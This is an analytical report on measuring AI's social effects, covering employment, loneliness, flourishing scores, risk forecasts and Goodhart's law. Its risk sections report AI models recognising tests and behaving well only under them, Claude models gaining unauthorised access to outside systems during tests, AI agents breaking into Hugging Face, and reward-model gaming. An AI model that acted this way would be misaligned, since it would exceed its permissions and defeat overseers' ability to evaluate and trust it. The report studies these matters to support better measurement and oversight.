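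Comparing users with non-users is riskier. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted business AI tools. AI may have helped them grow, but firms that are already growing also have more money to spend on AI. The same problem affects research on companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, twice. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. Repeating the survey helps establish which came first, but a divorce between the two surveys could make someone both unhappy and more likely to use the app.

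### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem with a randomised trial of 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group gave up AI assistants for two weeks and the other for a single day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, so participants could not simply switch to another.

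Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations in the two-week group compared with the one-day group, a small effect that would move a person from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also met more people face to face. Their working time did not change significantly, and their mood and broader psychological well-being did not measurably improve.

Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. About 42% of the written answers described little or no change in social life, but some people wrote that they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A study of companion apps alone would have missed this effect.

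The trial has limits. People knew which group they were in, and everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might have refused. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was slightly larger, at 0.16 standard deviations, but only 442 people answered that survey. The two-week group also said they were using AI much less than the others, but the records some participants shared showed no significant difference. Self-reported use therefore needs to be checked against usage records.

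Even a perfect version of this trial would not show what happens when a whole society adopts AI. A participant who gave up AI for two weeks could call a friend with a question because the friend was still willing to answer. If most people had lost the habit of helping each other, the same two weeks might not bring the participant much company.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. It found no significant difference in loneliness or social health. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' result, because starting a brief daily chat is very different from losing a tool one already relies on. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes a third trial, in which people who spent three weeks with more flattering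 chatbots became less satisfied with in-person contact. Ruan and colleagues want more trials with a group that uses no AI, because comparing two chatbots cannot show whether people would be better off with neither.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Researchers can't randomly assign AI to half the economy, so studies of its effects on jobs mostly compare occupations. A common measure of an occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that a language model could help people do in half the time or less. Tasks that would also need other software count partially. This measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it.

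*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) applies such a measure to records from the American payroll company ADP. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

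Several findings suggest AI contributed. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the economists leave out technology firms. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks. But the gap shrinks after an adjustment for education, some of it began before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

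Government data allow a comparison with earlier periods. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used employment records from 21 American states to compare late 2025 with the year before ChatGPT. Their results imply these changes in employment:

| Age | Exposed industries | Other industries | Exposed relative to other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22–24 | −13% | +9% | −20% |
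| 35–44 | +2% | +7% | −5% |

The last column divides one change by the other, so for young workers it is roughly 0.87/1.09 = 0.80, a fall of 20%. Exposed industries may be declining for reasons that affect workers of every age, so Meng and Chen also adjust for the change among older workers. Dividing by the older workers' figure gives 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, a relative decline of about 16% for young workers.

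The same calculation gives a decline of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18% for that of 2008–2009, neither of which was related to generative AI. One difference from the recent episode is that exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier ones. Meng and Chen conclude that young people's access to these jobs has probably weakened, but that industry-level data cannot show why. They want records of individual employers' hiring decisions, linked to when each employer began using AI.

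Denmark already has something close to this. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys about chatbots to official records of pay and hours. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, describes surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings or hours in the two years after ChatGPT's launch and could rule out one larger than 2%. According to the earlier version, this was also true of early-career jobs and intensive users. But employers had reorganised tasks, and some people who used chatbots had moved to better-paid occupations.

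Employment among young Danes in exposed jobs has lost ground, much as it has among young Americans. But Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports, in a review of the research, that this pattern was no different at firms that encouraged chatbots than at firms that did not. This is stronger evidence against blaming AI than the recession comparison, because it takes into account which firms adopted AI. It could still miss an effect that reaches every firm. If one accounting firm uses AI to win customers from another, the second may stop hiring graduates without having bought any AI itself. The Danish result also covers only the period to late 2024, when AI systems were much weaker than they are now, and the same review cites an American study that found junior employment falling sharply at firms that adopted AI.

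On present evidence, AI has not caused mass unemployment, but it may have made it harder for young Americans to start certain careers, though how much harder is unknown.

### Measuring flourishing

Jobs and loneliness are only two parts of a life. Ruan and colleagues propose a broader set of measures, called Flourishing Metrics, which covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Each combines survey answers with other records. For relational well-being, for example, an evaluator might ask people whether they feel lonely and also count how many volunteer. The total, F, is a weighted average:

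F = w₁ × physical + w₂ × emotional + … + w₆ × planetary

The weights add up to one and represent a society's priorities. A second measure, Return on Flourishing, divides the change in F by the cost of the project:

Return on Flourishing = (F afterwards − F before)/cost

This formula does not separate the effects of AI from the effects of other changes. Suppose a company introduces AI in half its offices during a recession. The score falls from 70 to 67 in those offices and from 70 to 65 in the others. The formula gives the AI project a loss of 3 points, even though it brought a gain of 2 points compared with the offices that did not yet have AI.

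The text around the formula is better than the formula. It requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and it suggests introducing AI in stages so that late adopters can serve as the comparison group. A project may be expanded only if no dimension falls below an agreed minimum, no group suffers an unacceptable loss, and the result holds up under other reasonable weights. In a hypothetical example, AI raises a company's output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, security and a sense of meaning, so the company would have to redesign the project before expanding it.

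Ruan and colleagues have not calibrated the measure's weights or run a field trial, and they say it is not ready to steer an AI system. Some of the data would also be hard to interpret. For example, sickness absence may rise because work is making people ill or because a new policy lets sick people stay at home.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* proposes Ruan's Flourishing Value Theory to explain what such measures should count. The theory defines the value of an AI project as the lasting difference it makes to people's ability to flourish, compared with a credible alternative. Evaluators would first draw up a profile of who gains and loses in each dimension. They could then combine the profile into a score for a particular decision, but no score could justify breaching minimum standards for health, freedom from manipulation, the treatment of minorities or the environment.

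Ruan compares two imaginary firms that use identical AI to halve the labour needed for each unit of output. One quickly dismisses staff and monitors those who remain, while the other shares the profits and shortens the working week. The firms would have similar productivity figures but different profiles. The example shows why a study should evaluate both the system and how an employer uses it.

The theory is only a sketch that deliberately contains no equations, and nobody has applied it to data. It usefully makes attribution part of the definition of value, but researchers still have to find a comparison group. Ruan's research agenda calls for phased introductions, groups that abstain from AI and long follow-up, methods that labour economists and psychologists already use.

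### The Human Utility Factor

Kandasamy, who proposed the Gini-adjusted GDP index, has also designed a score for automation itself. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, multiplies three components:

HUF = agency × well-being × economic stability

Agency depends on how many people have jobs, whether they earn a living wage and whether they get to use the time that machines save. Well-being depends on time for family and rest. Economic stability combines income per person, inequality and employment. The total is zero if any component is zero.

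Suppose machines take over 10 hours of a 40-hour working week, and workers get three of those hours for their families and three for rest. The model assumes that they previously had 7 hours for family and 8 for rest on working days. Well-being is then √(10/7 × 11/8) = 1.40, compared with 1 before. With American inequality and the paper's other standard settings, the full calculation is:

| | No automation | 10 hours automated |
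|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Well-being | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Economic stability | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| HUF | 0.90 | 1.19 |

The score rises by about a third, entirely because of the extra free time. But those six hours are an assumption, and nobody has observed workers getting them. Automation's effects on wages and inequality are also assumed. The results follow from the designer's assumptions, so they can't show whether automation causes these changes.

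Kandasamy tested the score in simulations loosely based on the United States, Canada and northern Europe, but has not checked its predictions against what happened to real workers. One setting also appears to have a misplaced decimal point. The paper cites an estimate that current AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66% over a decade, but enters this ceiling as 0.066, which is 6.6%. The error affects the paper's main policy rule, a minimum share of the saved hours that workers must get before automation does any good. For the United States, the formula puts this share at about 24%, but correcting the decimal point raises it to about 76%.

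The simulations exposed a flaw in the score. When Kandasamy let software agents learn to maximise it, they automated 30 to 40 hours of work a week and pushed wages below a living wage, because the gain in free time raised the score more than the loss of income lowered it. He concludes that governments would have to enforce a minimum level of redistribution separately.

### Records that already exist

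Several organisations already publish regular data on AI and people's lives, though each covers only a small part of the subject.

| Source | What it covers | How often | Who controls the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canaries Dashboard | US employment by age and exposure to AI | Monthly | ADP and Stanford |
| Anthropic Economic Index | Tasks people give to Claude, by occupation | Every few months | Anthropic |
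| Current Population Survey | US employment by age and occupation | Monthly | US government |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | US hiring, departures and pay | Quarterly | US government |
| Ipsos AI Monitor | Attitudes to AI in about 30 countries | Yearly | Ipsos, a polling company |
| AI Incident Database | Reports of harm involving AI | Continuously | A nonprofit |
| OECD incidents monitor | News reports of AI incidents and hazards | Continuously | OECD |

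The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll research on young workers. It follows 25,000 firms that employed 4.6 million people with a known occupation in November 2022. Because it includes only firms that stayed in the sample for five years, it misses jobs at start-ups and at companies that closed. It also depends on ADP, since no outsider could rebuild the series without the company's records.

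Anthropic's index is based on conversations with its model Claude. It distinguishes automation, in which people hand over a whole task, from augmentation, in which they work on the task with the model. The Stanford lab combined the index with the payroll data and found that young people's employment had fallen or grown more slowly in occupations with more automation. It found no clear pattern for augmentation. This analysis required both companies' records. However, the index covers only Anthropic's users, and Anthropic decides what to publish.

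Usage records can also mislead about where AI affects people's lives. In a study of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations, which Zhao and colleagues cite, only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection. That share may understate ChatGPT's effect on people's social lives, because the deactivation trial suggests that ChatGPT can affect them through questions about spreadsheets and recipes that people might once have asked each other.

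Opinion surveys such as the Ipsos monitor show whether people are hopeful or nervous about AI and how this varies between countries. They are much weaker evidence of AI's effects, because someone whose own job has improved can still fear for other people's jobs. Surveys of AI use are more directly relevant. The Stanford lab collects several of these and finds that use has generally grown at work and at home, although some recent surveys show it falling at work.

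Incident databases record harms that employment figures miss, such as a wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match or a fraud that used a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database relies on public submissions and editors, while the OECD finds incidents through automated news searches. Both depend heavily on what journalists report, so harms that victims never notice or never trace to AI will not appear. Neither records how often people use AI without harm. If reported incidents doubled while use tripled, reported incidents per use would have fallen even though the total grew.

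Statistical offices have the most representative data, but they publish some of it slowly and their surveys can be interrupted. The workforce indicators that Meng and Chen used in autumn 2026 ended in 2025, and the US government did not carry out the Current Population Survey in October 2025. Offices could make their data far more useful for identifying which changes AI caused by adding a few questions about how people use AI and linking the answers to existing records, as in Denmark. People would have to trust the government with information about their AI use, which may include things they have asked an AI but would not ask anyone they know.

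## How can dangers that have not yet happened be measured?

Trials and employment records show what AI has already done to people. They are much less useful for measuring harms that have not happened yet, especially catastrophes. Health, income and happiness can all improve until a catastrophe happens, so past improvement is weak evidence that the danger is small.

### Ten quiet years

Imagine two technologies. One has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and the other has a 0.1% chance. Their chances of getting through a decade without one are:

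2% a year: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

0.1% a year: 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 99%

Suppose one technology is twenty times as dangerous as another, but neither is likely to cause a disaster while it is being observed. Someone who initially thought a technology was equally likely to be either kind would be only 55% sure it was the safer kind after ten years without a disaster. Becoming 95% sure would take more than 150 such years, and the risk would have to stay constant throughout.

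Records are more useful for accidents that are common and survivable. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so a fault that doubled the crash rate would soon be visible in the figures. Extinction poses an extra difficulty because anyone alive to look back will find that humanity has survived, however lucky it was.

### Asking people for a probability

When a danger has no past record, the simplest way to estimate it is to ask people how large they think the risk is. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. These were his personal judgements, informed by what he knew of each danger.

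Larger exercises collect many judgements and make people defend them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions about world events. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then spent months arguing in teams, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, and revised their numbers. The median forecasts were:

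| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2100, caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI specialists) |

The two groups hardly converged. Ord's figure is higher than either, partly because it includes permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of respondents. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a narrower question about the chance that a failure to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so at least some of these answers were not careful calculations.

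Forecasters normally improve by checking their forecasts against what happened. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who gave extinction a 1% chance would score 0.0001 and one who gave it 6% would score 0.0036, but a single result like this would barely distinguish them.

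The tournament's organisers partly addressed this by rewarding participants for predicting each other's answers. That encourages forecasters to understand each other, though a whole group can share a mistake. Organisers can also score forecasts of nearer events. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it about 9%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. However, skill at predicting mathematics results may not carry over to predicting extinction.

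Risk estimates are timely, and they are comparable over time if organisers keep asking the same people the same question, but their validity is unknown. A rise in the median estimate from 3% to 6% would be useful evidence that informed people had become more worried, but it would not show that the danger had doubled.

### A developer's verdict of "low"

AI companies make narrower estimates, about their own models and over shorter periods. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses, among other dangers, misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with goals its developer did not intend might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has raised its rating of that risk from very low in February to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

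The verdict depends on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can conceal, that a severe fault affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist without Anthropic knowing, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from narrower faults.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

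A clean test result means little if the test would have come out clean anyway. Take a model that, before testing, has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned. One test would expose half of all dangerous models and never accuses a safe one. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to about 5%:

(0.10 × 0.5)/(0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3%

Now let the model recognise tests and behave well during them, so that the test exposes only one dangerous model in ten. A clean result then hardly changes anything:

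(0.10 × 0.9)/(0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90) = 9.1%

An outsider who saw only the clean result could not tell which calculation applied. Anthropic lists this problem, called evaluation awareness, among its report's limitations. METR (2026) had raised it in March when reviewing the company's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their check was fairly light because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing.

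METR had much more access for a second assessment, which covered the risk that AI would dangerously accelerate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check less of the evidence this time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

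The reason for a "low" risk rating matters as much as the rating. If a model is safe mainly because it is not capable enough to do great harm, the rating will become outdated as capabilities grow, and METR's measurements show them growing very quickly. A low rating based on good safeguards might stay accurate for longer. A reader who saw only the rating would not know which reason applied.

Ratings like these are also hard to compare. There is no agreed number for "low", and Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between the two reports. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks,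 but their training may only have taught the models to do well on them.

### Near misses and how to count them

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal a danger while there is still time to fix it.

Dangers that have not yet happened are hard to count, partly because the total depends on the unit chosen. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. An incident database could record this as one failure, eleven months of exposure or 133 million unprotected exchanges. Readers could not tell from any of these figures whether anyone asked for help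 with a weapon.

The count also depends on how hard people look. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. The company's first search had missed a set of transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed:

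| | Transcripts searched | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search | about 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Wider search | about 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

Between the first search and the second, the count rose by a third and the rate fell by a factor of about 2,500, though the models had behaved no differently. The first search covered cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The second also covered training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, most of which probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The smaller set, though incomplete, is the better denominator for judging how a model behaves when it has such an opportunity.

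The four incidents also can't be treated as independent warnings, because they all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and fixing one fault might have prevented them all. Claude itself reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the wider search had flagged, which is more than any human team could read. If Claude has a blind spot about its own conduct, the count will leave out the incidents it failed to recognize.

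Other companies may search less or publish less. A developer that examines half a billion transcripts and reports four break-ins can look worse than one that examined none. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee in September that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). He was testifying after AI agents built by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. To produce comparable counts, a reporting rule would have to define an incident, specify which logs companies must search and require them to state how many opportunities their models had to cause one.

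With such a rule, near misses would be among the better indicators of danger, because they are timely and investigators can often trace their causes. But a falling count could mean either that models behave better or that they hide more of their bad behavior. Near misses also give no warning of a catastrophe that happens the first time something goes wrong.

### How well could a society cope?

How much harm a dangerous model does depends partly on the society around it. A cyberattack that closes hospitals for weeks in one country may be a nuisance in another with good backups. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose measuring that difference with three groups of indicators, which they illustrate for two kinds of attack:

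| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability: background conditions that make harm more likely or worse | Use of internet banking; number and cost of past attacks | Hospital beds per person; presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity: ability to respond straight after a shock | Response teams; how widely organisations install security patches | Stockpiles of medicine; training for emergency crews |
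| Adaptive capacity: policies that reduce the risk over years | Training of security specialists; safer software design | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

Assessors could fill in the table with official statistics, questionnaires or expert judgement, then give a country a score or a label such as "high readiness". A developer might respond to a poor result by making its model refuse more requests in that country. A government could use the same table to decide where to spend money.

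Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia but did not attempt a score. They had no baseline because they had not defined adequate resilience or collected the same data for other countries.

Their data also show how much the results depend on the choice of indicator. Australia is in the top tier of the International Telecommunication Union's cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of its government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. It ranks fifth in the world for healthcare capacity on one index but has 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The trial uses the number of developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as its measure of cybersecurity professionals, although most of these developers are not security specialists. One entry is a B−, apparently given by Claude, for Australia's plan for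 chemical and biological emergencies.

The trial was most useful where it found specific gaps, such as Australia not requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. A government can act on that without knowing whether its overall resilience is 60 or 70 out of 100, so the framework seems better as a checklist than as a score.

The COVID-19 pandemic offered a rare chance to check whether indicators of this kind are valid. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which supplies much of the trial's data on biological risks, ranked the United States first for preparedness. This proved badly wrong, as more than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. The index was still informative on average. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for the age of each population and for unreported deaths, and found that countries with higher scores generally had fewer excess deaths.

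Gandhi and colleagues considered including loss of control over AI but left it out because researchers had not yet defined it clearly enough to assess a society's readiness for it. Hospital beds and security patches would help with some of the consequences, but counting them would not show whether anyone could shut down an AI system that resisted.

### Losing influence while growing richer

People might also lose control without any attack, accident or rebellious machine. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The other reason is that these systems depend on people to work, fight, pay taxes and think, so they cannot neglect people for long. AI could remove that dependence and thereby weaken people's ability to steer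 them.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of income. If AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose business to firms that don't. Wages will shrink, so people will have less influence as customers. A state that taxes AI companies instead of workers will also have less reason to listen to its citizens, as is often the case with governments that depend on oil revenue.

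Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would keep their purchasing power but would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising against limits on AI. Each step could be legal and profitable, and every AI system could be following its instructions.

In the milder version, people grow richer as they lose influence. Suppose output rises from 100 to 400 while the share of spending that people direct falls from 95% to 40%. People then direct 160 instead of 95, so they are much better off, but AI systems direct the other 240. GDP would have quadrupled, and most of the indicators on the United Nations dashboard might be improving too. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford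 necessities. By then it may be too late to reverse course, which would make this a slow form of the point of no return.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume continuous progress in AI, which war, regulation, a chip shortage or public resistance could interrupt. The objection makes the scenario less convincing as a forecast, but it doesn't weaken the case for measuring influence, because good measures would also show if the process had stopped.

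Another possible objection is that people would still own the machines and be able to vote. Shareholders who let managers run a company still control it, because they can replace the managers. But formal powers can fall out of use. British monarchs can still refuse to approve a law, but none has done so since 1708, and nobody treats it as a real power. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether people could still use their powers if they wanted to.

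Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures for each system:

| System | Suggested measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; money AI systems spend without supervision |
| Culture | Share of popular content created mainly by people; how common and how deep relationships with AI are; AI's ability to persuade |
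| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic processes still change outcomes |

Some of these measures would be hard to calculate. National accounts treat an AI system's earnings as its owner's income, so measuring AI's share of GDP would require new accounting rules. If a manager accepts an AI's advice 99 times out of 100, it is unclear which of them is making the decisions. Laws were growing longer and more complicated well before AI could draft them, so it would be hard to tell how much of their complexity is due to AI.

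The measures also count how much AI does, not how much influence people have lost. When a deaf person uses AI to follow a town meeting, the count of AI use goes up even though that person has gained influence. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers cannot yet separate helpful assistance from harmful displacement, and that they do not know at what level human influence would be critically weak.

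Testing whether people can still overrule an AI system would be more informative than counting how often they do. If officials reverse 5% of an AI's decisions on welfare claims, that could reflect careful supervision of a good system or careless supervision of a bad one. An auditor could insert a hundred decisions known to be wrong and count how many the officials catch. Officials who catch 90 still have some control, but if they catch only four, their approval does little to prevent errors.

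### Present conditions and the distant future

The further ahead people look, the less they know about which dangers to measure. They can still track general conditions that should help a society handle whatever dangers arise, such as income, education, health, peace and competent institutions. Several of these are on MacAskill's list for viatopia.

Economic growth can either lower or raise the risk of catastrophe. A defence against asteroids that cost $10 billion a year would take 0.1% of a $10 trillion economy but only 0.01% of a $100 trillion one. But growth also makes a weapons programme with a fixed price more affordable, and to more groups. New technology can also lower or raise the risk, since it brings both vaccines and the means to engineer a virus. Neither world output nor the pace of invention therefore shows whether the long-run risk is rising or falling.

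Peace and sound judgement have fewer obvious drawbacks. War between great powers could be a catastrophe in itself, and the fear of it gives governments a reason to deploy AI before they understand it. Possible indicators of the risk of war include the number of countries with nuclear weapons, how often armed forces go on high alert, and military spending. For judgement, one could track how accurate governments' forecasts are or how many scientific findings other laboratories can reproduce.

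These measures have weaknesses too. Richer countries tend to be more peaceful and better educated, but nobody knows whether deliberately improving one of these conditions would improve the others. We also can't wait a century to find out which measure best predicted how things went.

Of these candidates, peace seems the most useful to measure now. Countries have kept records of wars and alerts for decades, and border clashes and small wars happen often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. If a forecaster gives many pairs of countries a 10% chance of fighting, about one in ten of those pairs should fight, and anyone can check this within a few years.

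## What happens to a measure once people and AI systems steer by it?

An indicator becomes less reliable once governments, companies or AI systems try to raise it. Records of wars stay useful to forecasters because forecasters don't usually influence whether wars start. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when officials use them for control. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who may have made the point earlier, warned that the more a society relies on an indicator for its decisions, the more people will try to corrupt it. "Goodhart's law" now covers several different problems, which need different remedies.

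### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The simplest is selection noise. A measure equals the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest score also tends to pick a large error. Suppose true growth rates across countries average 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the errors in official figures are equally large. If both follow a bell curve, a country that reports 6% growth probably grew by about 4%:

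2 + 1²/(1² + 1²) × (6 − 2) = 4

A government that copied this country's policies would partly be copying luck. Manheim and Garrabrant write that every inexact measure has this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests it is the easiest of the four problems to overcome, because people can make the correction described above. That correction prevents disappointment, but if every country's figures are equally noisy, it leaves the ranking unchanged, so nobody learns which country really did best.

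Failures at extreme values are harder to anticipate. Energy use per person, one of Jason Crawford's measures of progress, has generally been higher where people live better, because homes and factories use the energy. If data centres used ten times as much energy as everyone else combined, energy use per person would rise elevenfold and would no longer show how well people lived. Studying more data from ordinary years might not reveal this, because the old relationship held in those years.

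People can also mistake what causes what. Firms that adopt AI may have been growing already, so if a government measured technological progress by AI adoption and subsidised licences, adoption could rise without the new users growing any faster. An AI system can go wrong in the same way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies models trained to score well on a learned imitation of human judgement, gives the example of informative answers, which are both longer and better. A model trained on such scores may learn to write longer answers that are no better.

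The fourth mechanism is deliberate gaming. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A company that received a bonus for every patent could split one invention into ten applications. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out because in 2022 its models were not powerful enough to manipulate a measure on purpose. By 2026 Anthropic was listing its models' ability to recognise tests among the limitations of its risk report.

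Stronger optimisation makes these problems worse. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very far from the goal. For example, an AI system might search a million policies for the one with the best forecast effect on welfare. If every forecast is wrong by a few per cent, the system will choose a good policy. If ten forecasts are a thousand times too high, it will probably choose one of those ten, which could be a disaster. If it searched only 100 of the policies, it would almost certainly miss all ten.

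### Growth figures and the lights seen from space

Gaming is hard to detect when the people who do it also publish the statistics. The Soviet Union executed the officials in charge of its 1937 census after they produced unwelcome results. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, looked for subtler pressure on statistics by comparing official GDP with the light that satellites detect at night. This light is a useful check because places tend to get brighter as their economies grow, and governments can't easily alter the satellite data.

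The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study describes data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, together with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom. An earlier version, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2018), sets out the method, which in simplified form is:

ln(GDP) = a × ln(light) + b × autocracy + c × autocracy × ln(light) + country and year effects

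The country effects remove permanent differences between countries, such as a habit of lighting motorways, and the year effects remove changes that affect every country at once, such as a new satellite. The term with b lets autocracies have more or less GDP than democracies for the same amount of light. The important number, c, shows whether the same growth in light comes with more reported GDP growth under an autocracy. If light tracked real output equally well everywhere and every government reported honestly, c would be zero.

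Martinez found that it was clearly above zero. His main estimate is that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% becomes 2.7%. Over 21 years, a country whose economy actually grew by 52% would report 75%. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), he said that five of the world's 20 fastest-growing economies are democracies according to official figures, and ten are after his correction. The earlier version, with fewer countries and data only to 2008, estimated the exaggeration at 15% to 30% in the most autocratic regimes. *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, a separate study that also used night-time light, had argued that authoritarian governments overstate their growth.

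The details also suggest manipulation. According to the 2018 version, the excess is larger in years of low growth and before elections. Among poor countries, it appears only after they have become too rich to qualify for a World Bank aid programme and so no longer have a reason to look poor. It appears in investment and government spending, which statisticians calculate from the government's own records, but not in household consumption, which surveys can check, or in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

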